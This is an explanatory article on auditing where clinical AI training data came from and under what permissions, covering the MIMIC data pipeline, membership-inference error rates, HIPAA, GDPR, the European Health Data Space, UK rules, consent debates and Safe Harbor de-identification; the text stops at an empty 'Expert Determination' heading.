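# Auditing the provenance of training data in clinical AI

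## What is a provenance audit of a clinical AI system?

Clinical AI is software that learns from patient records to help with care. Hospitals use it to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), to read scans and to draft notes. Developers also build clinical foundation models, which are large models that they pretrain on patient data and then adapt to many clinical tasks. In each case, the developer runs a training program that adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it) until its outputs fit a large collection of records.

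Hospitals collected the records to treat people, so training a model on them is a secondary use, which consent, privacy law and contracts all limit. Once the model is on sale, though, an outsider has no obvious way to tell which records went into it or whether the developer kept to those limits.

Provenance is the history of a piece of data: where it came from, who handled it, how they changed it and under what permission they used it. *Collaborative framework on responsible AI in LLM-driven CDSS for precision oncology* (Mathes, Ferber et al., 2025) uses a general definition, under which provenance is information about the "entities, activities, and people" behind a piece of data. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* cites a definition written for health information, which also covers every later use and alteration. This later history matters because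 a record can be well documented at first and lose that documentation as it changes hands.

A provenance audit is an independent check of a developer's claims about where its training data came from and how that data may be used. It is separate from clinical validation, because a sepsis alert may identify the right patients even if the developer had no right to use the records the alert was trained on.

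### How an X-ray report ends up in a product

An example is a chest X-ray from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, together with the radiologist's written report. The hospital is the source of MIMIC, a family of research datasets whose builders have described unusually well how they made them.

The report starts in the hospital's data warehouse, next to laboratory results, drug orders and bills. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, extracted the records of patients admitted to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2019. They left out anyone younger than 18 at the first visit and anyone on a list of people who needed enhanced protection. The hospital's ethics board waived individual consent and approved sharing the data. The record of permission can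 already be lost at this step, because the waiver is in a committee's file and the extracted tables hold only clinical data. The exclusion list is applied at extraction, so it misses anyone who objects later.

The team then transferred the data to servers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), merged records from the hospital-wide system with those from the bedside system in intensive care, and matched about 65,800 people to state death records by name, social security number and date of birth. Some of the data had originally come to the hospital from outpatient clinics. So a dataset known by one hospital's name has several sources, and each may have had its own terms. Unless someone labels every row with its source, an auditor cannot separate the sources afterwards.

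Then the team de-identified the data, which means removing or altering details so that a record no longer readily identifies a person. They gave each patient a random code, shifted all of that patient's dates by the same interval, and used two algorithms to blank out names and other identifiers in the free text. Other hospitals do this before any data leaves their site. Either way, de-identification protects patients but also removes the link between records and people that an auditor would most like to have. An opt-out list contains names or hospital numbers and the dataset contains random codes, so only someone who has kept the table connecting the two can check one against the other.

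Researchers can get a copy of the database after they complete a training course and sign a data use agreement, a contract that limits what they may do with the data. *Platelet trajectory patterns and 28-day mortality in ICU stroke patients* used version 3.1, which covers 364,627 patients.

The most provenance information is lost when a dataset is used to train a model. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, the public data sheet for a medical model that other developers can build on, lists MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays and reports from the same Boston hospital, among the training sources. It names the owners of the public datasets and adds that Google licensed "multiple diverse proprietary datasets." During pretraining, each small batch of records changes the weights slightly, and no weight corresponds to a single record. Afterward, the only evidence of the X-ray's origin is what the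 developer wrote down and whatever faint statistical trace the training left.

A vendor or a hospital may then fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller dataset of its own. The data used at this stage is easy to overlook. In *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical hospital that buys a note-writing model, which the seller had fine-tuned on old discharge summaries that still contained patient identifiers. When a clinician starts a line about a cardiology follow-up, the model completes it with a different patient's name and telephone number. A buyer who had read only the foundation model's documentation would have found nothing wrong.

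Finally, the vendor sells the product to another hospital, which now has a tool with two or more layers of training behind it, often from different companies. Contracts are supposed to connect these layers, but Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Dissolution of Continuity of Ethical Governance in Data Science Health Research*, point out that remedies are weak where contracts for commercial training leave out audit rights, withdrawal conditions or deletion. They also warn that reviewers may see one intact item, such as an approval number or a tidy provenance trail, and stop looking, even though the permission behind a complete trail may no longer be valid.

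### Origin, permission and exclusion

An audit may test three separate claims, and the evidence that settles one of them may do nothing for the others.

The origin claim is about where the data came from, for example that the model learned from MIMIC-CXR and certain licensed collections. A positive claim like this is the easiest to support, since an auditor can look for signs that the named data was used in training. A claim that the developer used only those sources is much harder to support.

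The permission claim is that the terms attached to the records allowed this use, by this company, at this time. These terms can't be recovered from a model's weights, so the auditor has to compare them with what the developer did. Permission may change as the records pass from one holder or use to another, even if the data stay the same. Tonekaboni and colleagues give the case of patients who agreed to medical research and whose hospital, years later, contributed their records to a general-purpose commercial model. The origin of those records is clear, but it is doubtful that the patients' agreement covered this use.

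The exclusion claim is that the developer kept certain records out of the training data, such as those of patients who opted out or those from a hospital whose agreement had expired. A single forbidden record disproves it, but it is the hardest of the three claims to prove because an audit that finds none may have missed some.

Part of the difficulty lies in the arithmetic of training. In the standard method, the program takes a batch of *b* records, works out for each record the change in the weights that would reduce the model's error (its gradient, *g*), and moves the weights by the average:

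new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b) / b

where η is a small number that sets the step size. Only the average counts, so two different batches can produce almost the same step. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, used this to show that a dishonest developer could take a true training log, swap out the batches containing a withdrawn record, and present a log in which that record never appears but which leads to nearly the same model. They compare it to a Lego castle built from friends' bricks. If one friend wants a brick back, the builder can paint another friend's brick to match, hand that over and leave the castle alone. Their conclusion is that neither the model nor its log can formally prove that a record was absent, and that an auditor can only check whether the developer followed a sound procedure.

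That result concerns what can be proved, and the situation in practice is somewhat better. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that a verifier who recomputes the training steps can easily detect the known ways of faking a log.

Small discrepancies are a harder problem. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) concede in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that any check requiring much less computation than repeating the whole training run will almost certainly miss a false claim that differs from the truth in only a few records, such as those of five withdrawn patients in a dataset of several hundred thousand. Testing the finished model does not solve this either, because a record can influence a model even when a test fails to detect it, as Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *SMI*.

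### What counts as evidence

Documents are the oldest kind of evidence. They include consent forms, ethics approvals, data use agreements, licences, and the data sheets that developers publish with their models. Mathes and colleagues list what the documents for a clinical language model should contain, including the data sources, the number of patients and duplicates, the exclusion criteria, the collection period, the de-identification method, consent for any data that is not anonymous, and ethical approvals. Only documents can establish permission, but developers usually write them, and they tend to describe only the datasets. According to *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026), developers of language models rarely link end-to-end provenance to their training and evaluation records. *AI Model Passport* (2025) attributes the difficulty of tracing how a health model was developed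 to a lack of integrated tools.

Records made during training are stronger because they tie the documents to the model. Choi and colleagues propose that the developer hand over a transcript consisting of the training data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier then re-runs selected stretches of training and compares the results with the checkpoints. This can take as little as 1.3% of the original training computation. The developer must have fixed and stored the order of the data and the random starting values, so the method cannot be used on a model whose developer did not. The verifier must also see the training data, which in medicine means giving someone else access to patient records.

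Auditors can test a finished model without any cooperation beyond being able to use it. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given record was in the training data, and dataset inference combines weak signals from many records to test whether a whole collection was. Both check whether the model is slightly too confident on data it may have been trained on. The results are probabilities and mainly concern the data's origin, and a negative result is only weak evidence that the data was not used.

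### Who audits, and what they can see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access into levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and look at outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access includes the weights and the model's internal workings. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, internal test results and training data. In their comparison, only outside-the-box access lets an auditor evaluate the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) likewise notes that white-box access does not typically include the training data.

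The four most likely auditors of a clinical system start from very different places.

| Auditor | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Documents the developer files, and some legal power to ask for more | Routine access to weights and training data |
| Hospital buyer | Use of the product, its contract and data sheet; sometimes a local copy of the model | Training data, and the permissions given by other hospitals' patients |
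| Data owner, such as a hospital that shared records | The original records, the agreement, the opt-out list, and similar records it never shared | The model, unless it is public or the contract grants an audit |
| Patient | Their own record | Nearly everything else |

The main practical problem is that one organisation usually has the records and another has the model. For example, a Boston hospital could test a product for its own X-rays if it had access to the product, but the hospital that bought the product doesn't have those X-rays. Access also depends on how the developer releases the model. Tonekaboni and colleagues distinguish public release, where anyone can query the model through a web page or download its weights, from local deployment inside a health system's secure environment, where patients cannot query the model.

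### Error rates

Tests on a finished model make mistakes. Two standard measures of their accuracy are the true positive rate, the share of training records that a test correctly flags, and the false positive rate, the share of unused records that it wrongly flags. To measure these rates, an auditor needs some records that the developer is known to have used and comparable held-out records that the developer is known not to have used.

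Suppose the test gives each record a score, with higher meaning "more likely used", and that the auditor tries it on five records of each sort:

- used in training: 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3
- held out: 0.7, 0.4, 0.35, 0.2, 0.1

If the auditor flags everything above 0.55, the test catches three of the five used records, a true positive rate of 60%. It also flags one of the five held-out records, a false positive rate of 20%. Both rates depend on the cut-off. The AUROC summarizes performance over all possible cut-offs, and it equals the chance that a randomly picked used record scores higher than a randomly picked held-out one. Here the used record scores higher in 20 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.0.

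A test with an AUROC of 0.80 is far too inaccurate to support an accusation that a developer used particular records. If a hospital ran this test on 10,000 of its records, of which the developer had used 100, it would correctly flag about 60 and wrongly flag about 1,980. A judge considering one patient's record would have to accept a method that wrongly implicates an innocent developer one time in five.

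Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore argue for judging tests by their true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less. Most earlier tests did poorly by that standard. The two ways of scoring can rank tests very differently. A test that identifies a tenth of the used records with certainty and guesses at the rest has an AUROC of only 0.55, yet the records it is certain about are more useful in a dispute than anything the 0.80 test produces. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% also takes at least a thousand held-out records. With five, the smallest rate above zero that an auditor can observe is 20%.

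Even a thousand may not be enough, because the false positive rate an auditor can measure may differ from the one that matters. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) defines the relevant rate as the chance that the test would flag this particular record if the developer had trained the model without it. Measuring that directly would mean retraining the model many times, so auditors instead count how often the test flags other unused records. In one of the paper's examples, half of all models trained without the record would still do well on it, while no model does well on the other unused records. The auditor then measures a false positive rate of zero when the true rate is 50%.

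Similar records cause a related error, which is a concern for chest X-rays because many look alike. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests frequently flag unused records that closely resemble a used one. They imagine an auditor who presents such a test to a judge as proof that a company trained on sensitive data. The company responds by running the same test on records that closely resemble the disputed one, and the test flags those too.

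## What permissions does patient data carry when it is used for training?

Even an error-free test would show only that a developer had used a particular X-ray. The developer's right to use it depends on where the hospital is, what the developer wanted the record for and which contracts came with it. Two companies could therefore hold identical copies of a record when only one of them can lawfully train on it.

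The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, binds only certain organisations, so a record can lose its protection when it passes to an organisation the law doesn't cover. It can also lose protection when it is de-identified. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost anyone who processes data about an identifiable person, so much of the argument there is about whether someone could still identify the patient.

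### The routes through HIPAA

HIPAA's Privacy Rule covers protected health information, which is identifiable health information that care providers, insurers and claims processors hold, or that other companies hold on their behalf. A hospital may use this information to treat patients and send bills. For other purposes, the hospital needs the patient's written authorisation unless one of the Rule's exceptions applies.

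An authorisation is a signed form that sets out which records the hospital may release, to whom, for what purpose and until when. A form for research may have no end date. Since 2013 the US Department of Health and Human Services has also accepted authorisations for future research, as long as a patient reading the form could reasonably expect that kind of use. Patients can revoke in writing, but this does not undo anything the hospital has already done in reliance on the form, so revoking after training does not entitle a patient to have the model changed. Developers rarely seek authorisations for old records. Collecting a signature from every patient in MIMIC-IV would be close to impossible, partly because many of them have died.

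Researchers can instead ask an ethics board or privacy board to waive authorisation. The board must find that the project poses no more than minimal risk to privacy, and that the researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver or without identifiable records. The researchers must have a plan to protect and then destroy the identifiers, and must promise in writing not to reuse the records or pass them on, with narrow exceptions such as other research that the Rule permits. A waiver for an academic study of sepsis therefore does not by itself let a company later use the same extract for a commercial product.

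HIPAA lets hospitals use patient data without a patient's signed authorization or a waiver for health care operations, which include assessing and improving the quality of their own care. A hospital that trains a sepsis alert on its own patients, for its own wards, has a good argument that this is quality improvement. The argument is weaker if the main aim is to produce generalisable knowledge, which HIPAA treats as research, and weaker still if the hospital plans to sell the alert. The purpose can also change without any change in the data. If an alert that began as a ward project later becomes a product, the auditor has to find out when that happened and whether anyone obtained new permission.

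Most commercial developers receive records as business associates, HIPAA's term for companies that handle protected health information on a hospital's behalf. Under its agreement with the hospital, a developer may do roughly what the hospital itself could do with the records, plus what it needs for its own administration. It may also combine records from several client hospitals to analyse those hospitals' operations. It is much less clear whether it may use the records to improve a product that it sells to others. Many developers avoid the question by negotiating a clause that lets them de-identify the records, because HIPAA does not restrict the use of de-identified data. They may not de-identify the records unless the agreement permits it, so whether patients' records end up in a commercial model can depend on one clause in a contract that the patients never see.

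A hospital can also share a limited data set, which omits direct identifiers such as names, telephone numbers and record numbers but may include dates, towns and full postal codes. The data set is still protected health information, and the hospital may share it only for research, public health or health care operations. The recipient must sign a data use agreement that specifies the permitted uses and forbids identifying or contacting the patients.

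Fully de-identifying patient records permits the widest use of them. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe the two methods that HIPAA accepts. Either an expert documents that the risk of identification is very small, or the hospital removes 18 categories of identifiers and has no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. HIPAA then no longer applies to the records, and a recipient can train on them, sell them or merge them with others. The hospital doesn't need the patient's permission to de-identify the records, because the HIPAA Privacy Rule counts de-identification as a health care operation.

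Other limits may still apply to patient data. The law firm Morgan Lewis lists state consumer-health laws, rules on research with human subjects, the conditions of an ethics board's approval and contractual restrictions. It advises hospitals to prohibit unauthorised model training in their data-use terms. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that evidence of a model reproducing patient information could undermine a hospital's claim that it has no actual knowledge of a way to identify people, though nobody yet knows how this requirement applies to leaks through a model.

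Patients have one tool of their own, the right to ask a hospital for a list of the outside parties that received their records in the previous six years. The list must include disclosures for research under a waiver, but it may leave out disclosures for health care operations, disclosures the patient authorised, limited data sets and de-identified data. It therefore misses most of the ways records reach AI developers.

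### Europe: two conditions for health data

Under the GDPR, a developer that trains on identifiable health records must satisfy both Article 6 and Article 9. Article 6 requires a legal basis, such as consent, a public task or a legitimate interest (an interest of the company that outweighs the effect on the people concerned). Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless one of a short list of conditions applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them. The conditions most relevant to training are explicit consent and scientific research based on EU or national law, with safeguards.

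Consent and the research condition both have weaknesses. The law firm Kennedys, in *Training AI on health data*, calls consent fragile because patients can withdraw it, and because it may be insufficient if the hospital was not transparent about the training use when it collected the data. The research condition depends partly on each country's law, so a project that is lawful in one member state may be unlawful in another. Kennedys also warns that the condition may not always cover the development of commercial products.

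The research label also affects purpose limitation, the principle that bars organisations from collecting personal data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. The GDPR treats further use for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if safeguards are in place. Calling its training "research" therefore helps a developer with two obstacles, so the label is one of the first things an auditor should question.

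Removing the obviously medical columns from a dataset is unlikely to avoid Article 9. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if an organisation collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, Article 9's prohibition covers the whole set.

### Pseudonymised data after EDPS v SRB

Researchers usually receive hospital records with codes in place of names. In September 2025, in a case about a failed bank, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such pseudonymised data is not always personal data for a recipient who lacks the key linking codes to names. Many lawyers had assumed that it was.

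The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, had collected comments from the former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent some of them, under codes, to the auditing firm Deloitte without having told the people who wrote them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the agency had broken its duty to inform them. In the summary *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), the Court gives two holdings that matter for training data:

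- Pseudonymised data is not personal data in all cases and for every person. If the codes effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
- The duty to inform people depends on the position of the organisation that collected the data, at the time of collection. It was therefore irrelevant to that duty whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

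The Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. The ruling concerned the data law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts notes in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* that this law and the GDPR share their definitions. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, uses "relative approach" to mean that the same file can be personal data in one organisation's hands but not in another's.

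A hospital that codes its records must therefore still tell patients who will receive them. The GDPR may not apply to the developer's training at all, provided the developer has no reasonable means of identifying the patients. An auditor cannot judge this from the dataset alone, because it depends on who holds the key to the codes, whether the developer could obtain it, and what other data the developer has to match against the records. An audit can also change the answer, because someone who brings the hospital's patient list to the developer's office to look for patients who opted out also brings the means of identifying them.

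### Can a model be personal data?

In 2024 Ireland's privacy authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the GDPR. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that it does not, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters. Authorities therefore have to assess each model separately.

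A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model or obtain it, deliberately or by accident, through queries. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. An authority may apply a stricter standard to a model that anyone can download than to one that only a hospital's staff can use.

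The evidence the EDPB wants authorities to examine overlaps heavily with what a provenance audit needs. It includes how the developer chose its sources, which ones it excluded, whether it considered pseudonymised or anonymous data, what filtering it did, and whether it used techniques that limit what a model can retain about any one person. Authorities should also look at tests against known attacks, including membership inference, though the EDPB points out that passing them is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. If the documents do not let an authority confirm that the developer took effective measures, the authority can treat this as a breach of the developer's duty to demonstrate compliance.

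If an authority finds that a developer trained a model unlawfully, it can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to delete the unlawful part of the dataset. If deleting only that part isn't possible, it can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider whether retraining would fix the problem.

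The consequences for later use depend on what the model retains:

- If it retains personal data and the same company deploys it, the original illegality may make the deployment unlawful too. Authorities decide case by case.
- If it retains personal data and a different organisation deploys it, such as a hospital that bought it, the authority will ask whether the buyer made an appropriate check. A buyer should consider whether the data came from a breach, and whether a court or authority has already found an infringement. The riskier the deployment, the more thorough the check should be.
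- If the developer made the model truly anonymous before deployment, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier illegality should not affect it.

A developer could train on patients' records against their wishes, prove that the model retains none of their personal data, and continue to sell the model. An authority could still punish the training itself, and national law may be stricter. The EDPB mentions an Italian provision that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection rules. But the GDPR generally applies only to personal data, so a company can keep benefiting from the training even if the model contains none.

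The opinion expressly leaves aside the conditions for health data and the compatibility of purposes, the two points where a clinical developer is most likely to fail.

### The 2026 proposals to change the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to a European Parliament briefing, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the package would have written into the definition of personal data that pseudonymised data is not personal for an organisation without the means to re-identify people. It would also have confirmed legitimate interest as a basis for training AI. Mondaq's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus package* describes a rule that would automatically treat further use of data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose.

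The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. It kept the existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a separate article on pseudonymisation keeps part of the Commission's idea. Coded data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it, but would become personal again if that party passed it to someone who can. A company that processes data on another's behalf, such as a vendor working on a hospital's instructions, would always remain under the GDPR.

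The Council text also allows companies to rely on legitimate interest when they develop or operate AI. The privacy organisation noyb, in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"*, argues that this would make almost any use lawful as long as it happened in the context of AI. KIberblick reads it more narrowly, because companies would still have to weigh their interest against those of the people affected, who would keep their right to object.

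The dispute matters less for hospital records than for social media posts because the Council's exception for health data covers only data that ends up in a training set incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A developer that sets out to collect patient records could not use this exception and would still need to meet one of the ordinary Article 9 conditions.

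None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council position and that Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The institutions will then have to negotiate a common text.

### Data permits under the European Health Data Space

The EU's European Health Data Space Regulation (2025/327) came into force in March 2025. For research on health records, it will replace many separate negotiations between hospitals and researchers with a permit from a public office.

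Each member state must set up a health data access body. A company, university or agency applies to it, describing the data it wants and the purpose. If the body approves, it issues a data permit, and hospitals and other holders must supply the records. The applicant gets anonymised data if that is enough for the purpose, and otherwise pseudonymised data without the key that links it to patients. The applicant works on the data inside a secure processing environment, a controlled computing space from which it can take only non-personal results. For AI, this seems to bring back the EDPB's question, since a developer would have to show that a trained model contains no personal data before taking it out.

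The regulation expressly permits the use of data to train, test and evaluate algorithms, including those in AI systems and medical devices, as part of health-related scientific research. Commercial developers can apply for a permit on the same terms as universities. Nobody may use the data to set insurance premiums, decide on job offers, advertise, or make decisions that harm a person on the basis of their records. Applicants must still name a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, because a permit does not provide one.

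Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. An opt-out applies only to permits that the access body grants afterwards. If a company obtained its permit in May and a patient opted out in June, the company may keep using that patient's record until the permit expires, which can take up to ten years, or longer with an extension. An auditor therefore needs the dates of both the opt-out and the permit for every patient who has opted out.

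Member states may also pass laws that let public bodies and organisations with public health tasks, but not ordinary commercial developers, use the records of people who opted out. The use must serve a purpose such as public health, official statistics or research of important public interest, and is allowed only if they can't get the data in another way in time.

The rules on secondary use begin to apply in March 2029 for most kinds of data, including health records, and in March 2031 for others, such as genomic data. Until then, European developers depend on national law and on the agreements they reach with individual hospitals. The new rules should be much easier for auditors to work with, because access bodies must publish the permits they issue and permit holders must publish their results.

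### The United Kingdom

After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own version of the GDPR, which has the same two-part test for health data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes clear that scientific research includes commercial research, which remains uncertain in parts of the EU. Researchers who want confidential patient information must also respect the common-law duty of confidence. In England and Wales, they need either the patient's consent or approval under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006.

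England also has a national data opt-out that lets patients stop the health service from using their confidential information for research and planning. It does not apply to data that the health service has anonymised or to studies the patient explicitly consented to. A developer may therefore have trained a model on an anonymised extract that includes patients who opted out, and neither the developer nor the hospital would have broken the rule.

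### Permission by contract: MIMIC

The MIMIC team de-identified its records, so HIPAA no longer restricts their use. The remaining restrictions are contractual and come from PhysioNet, the MIT-run platform that distributes the data.

PhysioNet gives access to individuals, so even colleagues on the same project must each verify their identity and sign their own data use agreement. Signatories promise to use the data only for lawful scientific research, to keep it secure, not to try to identify any person or institution in it, and not to share it with anybody else. They must report anything they find that might identify a patient, and share their code if they publish results. Either side can end the agreement, but the obligations concerning the data continue.

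After researchers began pasting text into chatbots, PhysioNet issued guidance in 2023 that the agreement's ban on sharing data with third parties applies to ChatGPT and companies' standard APIs. It recommended certain cloud services that would not keep the data or use it for training, and told users of Microsoft's service to opt out of human review, in which company staff may read what customers submit. Two researchers can therefore send the same discharge summary to the same model, and only one breaks the agreement, because their account settings differ. Testing the model would not reveal this, so an auditor would need the account's settings on the day of the request.

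Under MIMIC's guidelines, researchers should treat any model they derive from the data as sensitive and share it only through PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the data. A model trained on MIMIC whose weights are public therefore needs an explanation. The dataset's owners may have granted separate terms, but the auditor has to see those terms.

The agreement binds only the people who signed it. A company that obtains a copy from a careless researcher has made no promise to PhysioNet, and HIPAA does not restrict what the company does with de-identified data.

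### Is individual consent the right instrument?

Most of the routes above allow data to be used without asking the patient for permission. Whether patients should be asked is a long-standing dispute in research ethics, and commercial AI has intensified it.

The case for consent starts from the fact that patients tell doctors things they would tell nobody else because they need treatment, and that in doing so they do not agree to help a company build a product. Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of Informed Consent for Health Record Research*, adds that the possible harms go well beyond a privacy breach and include a loss of trust in doctors, stigma for groups that the research singles out, and unequal access to the resulting treatments. Ploug concludes that people have no strict duty to accept these harms for the benefit of others, so researchers have to ask for consent.

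The case for sharing patient data without individual consent rests partly on practicality and partly on fairness. Larson, Magnus and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics of Using and Sharing Clinical Imaging Data for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that once a scan has served the patient's care, it should be treated as a kind of public good, because today's patients benefit from what doctors learned from earlier ones. On this view, hospitals may share data without individual consent if they protect privacy, but they may not profit by selling exclusive access to it.

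There is evidence that asking every patient for permission distorts the data. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (De Man et al., 2023) reviewed studies of consent for reusing health records. In the one study that tried both methods, 21% of patients agreed when asked to opt in, and about 96% stayed in when they were included unless they opted out. People who opted in were more likely to be male, better educated and richer. A model trained only on their records might work less well for everybody else.

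Defenders of consent can fairly reply that the objection to opt-in forms doesn't rule out giving patients a choice, because an opt-out keeps nearly everyone in the data and still lets those determined to leave do so. Critics can answer that an opt-out is meaningful only if patients know it exists, and that under either system, few could predict what a general-purpose model will do with their records in ten years.

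Some writers therefore want to give the decision to somebody with the time and expertise to make it. Delacroix and Lawrence (2019), in *Bottom-up Data Trusts*, propose that people pool their data rights in trusts, whose trustees have a legal duty to act in the members' interest. Members could choose between trusts with different policies, for example one that refuses commercial training and one that allows it for a fee. In a permit system such as the European one, an informed body also makes the decision, but it answers to the state, and patients can't choose another. An objection to both is that applicants could capture the trustee or official, who would then approve every application and leave patients unprotected.

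The right arrangement depends largely on what consent is for. If it is meant to limit harm, a competent permit office probably does that better than a form patients sign on admission. If it is meant to let people refuse to take part in something they object to, such as a company's profits, no official can refuse for them, and they need at least an opt-out that works. The European regulation combines permits with an opt-out, which seems the most defensible of the available arrangements, although opting out does not affect permits already granted.

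Permits are also easier to audit than consent. An auditor can compare one permit, with one stated purpose, with what the developer did. Checking consent means matching hundreds of thousands of forms, in different versions and with different dates, to records that no longer have names on them.

| Route | What an auditor would have to verify |
|---|---|
| HIPAA authorisation | A signed form for each patient, whose wording covers this use and this recipient; the dates of any revocations |
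| HIPAA research waiver | The board's decision and findings; that the training matches the project it approved; the promise not to reuse the records |
| Health care operations | That the hospital's purpose was its own quality of care, and when, if ever, it became research or a product |
| Vendor acting for a hospital | The business associate agreement in force at the time, and any clause on de-identification or product improvement |
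| Limited data set | The data use agreement; that the hospital removed the direct identifiers; that the use was research, public health or operations |
| De-identified data under HIPAA | The method, the expert's report if there was one, who carried it out and with what authority; state law and contract terms |
| GDPR, identifiable or coded records | An Article 6 basis and an Article 9 condition; what the hospital told patients; whether "research" is an honest description |
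| GDPR, developer claims the data is not personal | Who holds the key, whether the developer could get it, and what other data the developer could match |
| GDPR, developer claims the model is anonymous | Documents on sources and training; results of extraction and membership tests; who can reach the model |
| European Health Data Space (from 2029) | The permit, its purpose and date; opt-outs before that date; what left the secure environment |
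| UK confidential patient information | Consent or section 251 approval; that the holder applied the national data opt-out, or why it did not apply |
| Contract, as with MIMIC | A signed agreement for each person with access; which online services they used and how they configured them; the terms for releasing the model |

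## How does de-identification work, and where has it failed?

Because HIPAA stops applying to de-identified records, the main privacy question for many US training datasets is whether the hospital de-identified them properly. HIPAA accepts two methods, Safe Harbor and Expert Determination. HHS, the US health department, explains both in its guidance and says that neither removes all risk of someone linking a record back to a patient.

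### Safe Harbor

Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 fixed types of identifier, whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members. Most are obvious, such as names, telephone numbers, email addresses, social security numbers, medical record numbers, fingerprints and full-face photographs.

The hospital may keep the patient's state and the first three digits of the ZIP code (the US postal code), but it must change those digits to 000 if the area they cover has 20,000 people or fewer. It may keep the year of an admission or a blood test but not the day or month, and any age above 89 becomes "90 or older." The final entry on the list covers any other unique number, characteristic or code. HHS gives the example of an occupation listed as current president of the state university.

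The list applies to doctors' typed notes as well as database columns, but it covers little of the medical content, so diagnoses, drugs and laboratory values can stay.

The second condition is that the hospital has no actual knowledge of a way to identify someone from what remains. HHS reads "actual knowledge" narrowly, as "clear and direct knowledge." A hospital fails the condition if it knows that a record describes the birth of an unusually large number of babies and that the press covered the birth. It does not fail just because its staff have read studies about re-identification.

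### How ordinary details single out one person

The list is strict about places and dates because they are so revealing in combination. Suppose a hospital releases these six invented records without names:

| Record | Sex | Birth date | ZIP code | Diagnosis | Birth date and ZIP code after Safe Harbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | F | 14 March 1961 | 02139 | Asthma | 1961, 021 |
| B | M | 14 March 1961 | 02139 | Depression | 1961, 021 |
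| C | F | 2 September 1961 | 02139 | Breast cancer | 1961, 021 |
| D | F | 14 March 1961 | 02141 | Diabetes | 1961, 021 |
| E | F | 9 July 1974 | 02139 | Hip fracture | 1974, 021 |
| F | M | 30 November 1974 | 02141 | Stroke | 1974, 021 |

A neighbour knows that a woman who lives in 02139 and was born on 14 March 1961 is in the file. Four of the records belong to women, three of those have her ZIP code, and only record A also has her birth date, so the neighbour learns that she has asthma. Her sex, ZIP code or birth date alone would not have identified her, because each one fits three or four records.

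After Safe Harbor de-identification, the neighbour can use only the patient's sex, birth year (1961) and the first three digits of her ZIP code (021) to look for her record. These details match records A, C and D, so she might have asthma, breast cancer or diabetes.

Record B is still the only one in the file for a man born in 1961. Whether that identifies him depends on what the attacker already knows. A stranger learns little, because many men born in 1961 live in the area and any of them could be the patient. But a colleague who knows that a particular man of that age is in the file can learn from the record that he has depression.

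HHS explains that a stranger can re-identify a patient only if the patient's record is unique, another source contains names, and the two share details that connect them. It cites an estimate that the combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, or more than 100,000 people. With the full birth date and five-digit ZIP code instead, the share is over 50%.

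### Expert Determination

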